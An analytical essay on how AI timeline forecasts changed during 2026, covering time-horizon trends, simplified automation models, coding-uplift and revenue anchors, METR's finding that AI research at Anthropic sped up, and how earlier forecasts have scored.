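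With Lifland's central settings, the new model moved the date for a superhuman coder, a similar but somewhat stronger milestone, from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from assuming that AI contributes less to research before it can do all the coding. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to software research, and an error in its code exaggerated how much early systems would help. Slower projected growth in computing and staff, an allowance for experiments, and changes to other estimates added about a year each. The group said that improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence about AI did.

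### Whether the trend bends upwards

The model can also let each doubling of the horizon require less progress than the one before. Kokotajlo thought this had to happen eventually, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon. In a toy version of the argument, which he discussed with AI Futures Project readers, a person's performance on a task after t hours is p₀ + p × t, and an AI's is q₀ + q × t. The AI starts ahead, so q₀ is larger than p₀, but it gains less from extra time, so q is smaller than p. The person catches up after

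t = (q₀ − p₀) / (p − q)

hours, which is the AI's horizon. As q approaches p, the horizon grows without limit, even if q improves at a steady pace.

One reader, a physicist, objected that any real system has limits, and that people's and machines' performance levels off if they work on something long enough. Chess programs became far better than grandmasters without solving infinitely long puzzles. On this view, the trend stays exponential, and an AI is already superhuman at coding once it can reliably do a month's work. Kokotajlo agreed that straight lines were an oversimplification but thought curved ones led to the same conclusion. He also accepted an exponential trend with a lower requirement as a reasonable alternative. The disagreement is partly about what a horizon of 100 years would mean, since nobody has timed a person on such a task.

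Small changes in the time from one doubling to the next have a large effect on the forecast date. If the horizon must double 16.3 times and every doubling takes four months, the wait is about five and a half years. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the wait is under three years. If each takes 10% more, it is twelve and a half. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note from February 2026, Thomas Kwa reports the same sensitivity in the full model, where the parameter for this change in doubling time could move the Automated Coder's forecast arrival from 2028 to 2049.

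Its value can't yet be determined from the data. Horizons grew faster after 2024, as they would on a bending curve, but so did scores on other benchmarks, where nobody expects such a bend. In December 2025, Kokotajlo leaned towards a different explanation, that companies had begun to scale up reinforcement learning and would have to slow down once it took up most of the training budget. His own date moved from 2029 to 2034 if he assumed a purely exponential trend, and back to 2030 if he also assumed that the horizon doubled every four months.

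### A model with eight parameters

Kwa thought the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters, was too sensitive to a poorly defined quantity, and built a version with eight that does without time horizons. Its milestone is the automation of 99% of AI research and development. Let C be computation, S the efficiency of software and f the share of research tasks that AI can do. Then

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

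where C × S is effective compute, E is the amount at which AI can do half the tasks, and v describes how quickly automation spreads as effective compute grows. Software improves at the rate

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is the number of human researchers. They work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so automating 90% of the tasks makes their labour ten times as effective. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and computation, and β measures how much harder it becomes to find improvements.

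Kwa designed the model to be cautious. In it, AI never fully automates the research, and the model does not build in any acceleration of the trend. It assumes that computation grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that, and that software efficiency initially grows fivefold a year. The median date for 99% automation is 2032.

A hand calculation shows that most of the uncertainty comes from v. To get from half the tasks to 99% of them, effective compute has to grow by a factor of 99^(1/v). Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, so this factor is between about 1,000 and 240 million. At the starting growth rate of 13-fold a year, that takes between 2.7 and 7.5 years. v plays the same role as Davidson's gap between the easiest and hardest tasks, and it is just as hard to measure.

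Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. The simpler model shows that a forecast can give an early date without assuming that the trend bends upward. But it is not independent evidence for 2032, because Kwa took the inputs partly from other forecasting models and from asking around. Kwa also couldn't test the model on the past, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

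### The measure runs out

On 14 January 2026 Cotra, who had since joined METR, predicted the 50% time horizon for the end of the year. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance of more than 40. In February METR estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In early March METR corrected a bug in its modelling and lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. Cotra wrote that month that her forecasts already looked much too conservative, and she guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

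Cotra had assumed two doublings a year, a rule of thumb taken from the trend since 2019. If she had used the trend since 2024, her median would have been about 43 hours, and the rate for 2025 alone would have given 54 hours. She had made a similar mistake in 2020, when she chose a slower rate of algorithmic progress than the measurements suggested.

METR was also running out of hard tasks. Its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 tasks in the set would take a person more than eight hours, and METR had timed people on five of them. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least once. The Decoder later reported that METR put another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Kokotajlo had worried in December that this would happen by 2027, because longer tasks cost more to build and to pay people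 to do.

Cotra also questioned whether very long horizons mean much. Counting the mentions of horses in *Anna Karenina* might take one person ten hours, but 300 people with a page each could do it in a minute. METR chose tasks that are hard to split like this, but most projects that take months consist of smaller pieces. If AI managers can divide a project among AI workers, agents that can do 80 hours of work might be able to make progress on projects of any size. She doubted that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might take two months. Still, she kept her estimate of a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that dismissing all technical staff would slow progress by only a quarter. A few others had told her in January that this estimate was a bit high.

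The AI Futures Project also moved its dates earlier. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They now thought horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months instead of five and a half. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. At a doubling every four months, that cut alone brings the forecast forward by about half a year. Opus 4.6 therefore affected the forecast both through its measured horizon and through his opinion of how long a horizon was needed.

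### Uplift and revenue as anchors

In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two anchors that avoid the question of what horizon is enough. The one they trusted most was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They assumed that the excess over 1 doubles at regular intervals:

uplift = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(m/d)

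where u₀ is today's uplift, m the number of months from now and d the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo estimated that engineers were working twice as fast, that d was five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028.

The result doesn't depend much on today's uplift. The lowest value Kokotajlo considered, 1.04, delays the date by less than two years, and the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in April brings it forward by about eight months. But the evidence for the doubling time is weak. Kokotajlo drew on Anthropic surveys in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 within seven months. However, the earlier figure was a median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one was a geometric mean from a different survey. He chose a longer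 doubling time than these figures imply, partly because he deferred to other researchers.

METR's work shows how hard uplift is to measure. In February 2026 METR reported that its latest experiment had become unreliable because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, which probably biased the measured speed-up downwards. Self-reports may overstate the gain. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, people estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold a year later. These figures imply that the gain above 1 doubles about every seven months. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people misjudge such gains. Also in May 2026, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

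The other new anchor was the revenue of the leading AI company. That revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, and the authors extended this trend to estimate revenue at the arrival of an Automated Coder. In their model, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to the index. They also began to display the index instead of effective compute, because they considered the idea that a single figure for training compute determines ability "increasingly fraught".

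The August medians for the Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Kokotajlo took some confidence from getting similar dates from time horizon, uplift and revenue. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the same person guessed the inputs for all three, and the authors acknowledged that they might unconsciously have chosen values that confirmed their existing views.

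### A doubling of progress at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published the strongest evidence so far that AI was speeding up AI research. Its staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

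The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

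Outsiders can't check most of the case. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The public part of the case also depends on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, a reading that the internal models rule out.

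Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, argued that the finding implies a much larger speed-up for individual researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that effective compute grows through both algorithms and training compute. If only the algorithms have sped up, they must make up for the part that hasn't. Suppose algorithms used to supply a and computation c of the growth on a logarithmic scale. To multiply total growth by m, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor of

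x = m + (m − 1) × c/a

For m = 2, this is 3 if the two contributed equally and 2.5 if algorithms contributed two thirds. Research also needs experiments, which use computation. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by a factor of x squared, which Cotra put at roughly four to nine. She raised it to about ten because faster research uses up the easiest ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of 12.

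Squaring makes the answer very sensitive to the starting figure. METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The implied increase in labour is then a factor of about 2.6 to 25, if algorithms and computation contribute equally and before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra called her figure very uncertain. She wrote that naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration keeps compounding.

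### The November forecast

Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. At roughly this milestone, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. This is more demanding than the Automated Coder milestone because it includes choosing what to study and interpreting the results. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, which is close to most people's definition of AGI.

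| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

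Between August and November, Lifland went from expecting automated coding in 2030 to expecting automated research in 2027. METR's assessment was the biggest reason. Lifland and colleagues calculated that it implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

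They then extended several trends. Anthropic's figures for the share of its research tasks at each level of automation pointed to late 2027, and self-reported gains in researchers' productivity pointed to mid-2028. They also reran the AI Futures Model's forecast using only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. That result deserves the least weight, because the model had given METR's estimate less than a 4% chance, and the few simulations that fit may have matched by chance while the model was wrong about something else. They looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

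### Evidence against a general speed-up

METR's estimate covers one company, and Google DeepMind's experience was different, at least until October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI ability had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have been referring to more recent work or using a looser standard. The October report shows that a company can have AI write most of its code without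 measurably faster progress, which counts against any forecast that treats coding as the main bottleneck.

Some researchers still expect a long wait. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. Full automation covers much more than AI research, so the gap between 2027 and 2040 overstates the disagreement. For a closer comparison, Erdil gave a chance of about 20% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while the AI Futures authors had given 35% to 65% for something similar a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, found many other sceptics, but also reported that Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra on her 2020 forecast, now expected very rapid progress very soon.

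### How recent forecasts have scored

*AI 2027* made enough numerical predictions to be graded. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write it, estimated in February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August they put it at 70% to 90%. OpenAI's revenue had reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the best model scored 74.5%, below the 85% predicted for the middle of 2025.

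An article on Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. Progress on research uplift, which drives the whole *AI 2027* scenario, was only 17% of what its authors had predicted, mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. But in November, Lifland and colleagues read METR's assessment as showing that AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large swing within a year suggests that nobody has measured uplift well enough to say whether *AI 2027* is on course.

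In October 2026, Benjamin Todd compared a wider set of forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

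Todd's forecasts were also too slow. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Like Cotra, he had been unsure whether the faster trend since 2024 would last and had forecast progress somewhere between that trend and the older one. He and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little visible effect on employment and GDP by now. The scores are therefore evidence that people underestimated progress on tasks with clear answers, but much weaker evidence about when AI will be able to do most jobs, which is what forecasts of AGI are about.

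### The record of the brain-based forecasts

AI Futures based its own forecast on a benchmark instead of the brain, but wrote in December 2025 that brain-based forecasts had a "surprisingly good track record". It was referring particularly to Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg, and comparing them with what most people were probably predicting at the time. Yudkowsky had drawn the opposite conclusion from much of the same history.

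None of the three forecasters' dates for human-level AI has arrived. Their forecasts look good for now because they are close to newer ones, but the newer forecasts moved by years during 2026 alone and disagree with one another. If Lifland and colleagues are right, Kurzweil's 2029 and Legg's 2028 will look excellent and Moravec's 2040 will look late. Erdil's median, however, is also 2040. AI Futures also lists Moravec as having moved his AGI date from 2010 to 2040, but 2010 was his date for the hardware alone.

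Even if 2029 proves right, estimates of the brain's computing power may have contributed little to the forecast's accuracy. Someone applying Platt's law in 1999 would have said "thirty years" and reached the same date without any calculation. Kurzweil and Legg also left out the computation needed for training, which would have made their dates decades later, and the growth of training budgets, which would have made them earlier again. Such omissions can cancel out and leave a forecast near the right year. Cotra included both factors, but her date of 2050 now looks worse than the cruder forecasts.

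The record does support the more modest claim that human-level AI now looks far more likely to arrive within a few decades than to take the century or more that some experts expected.
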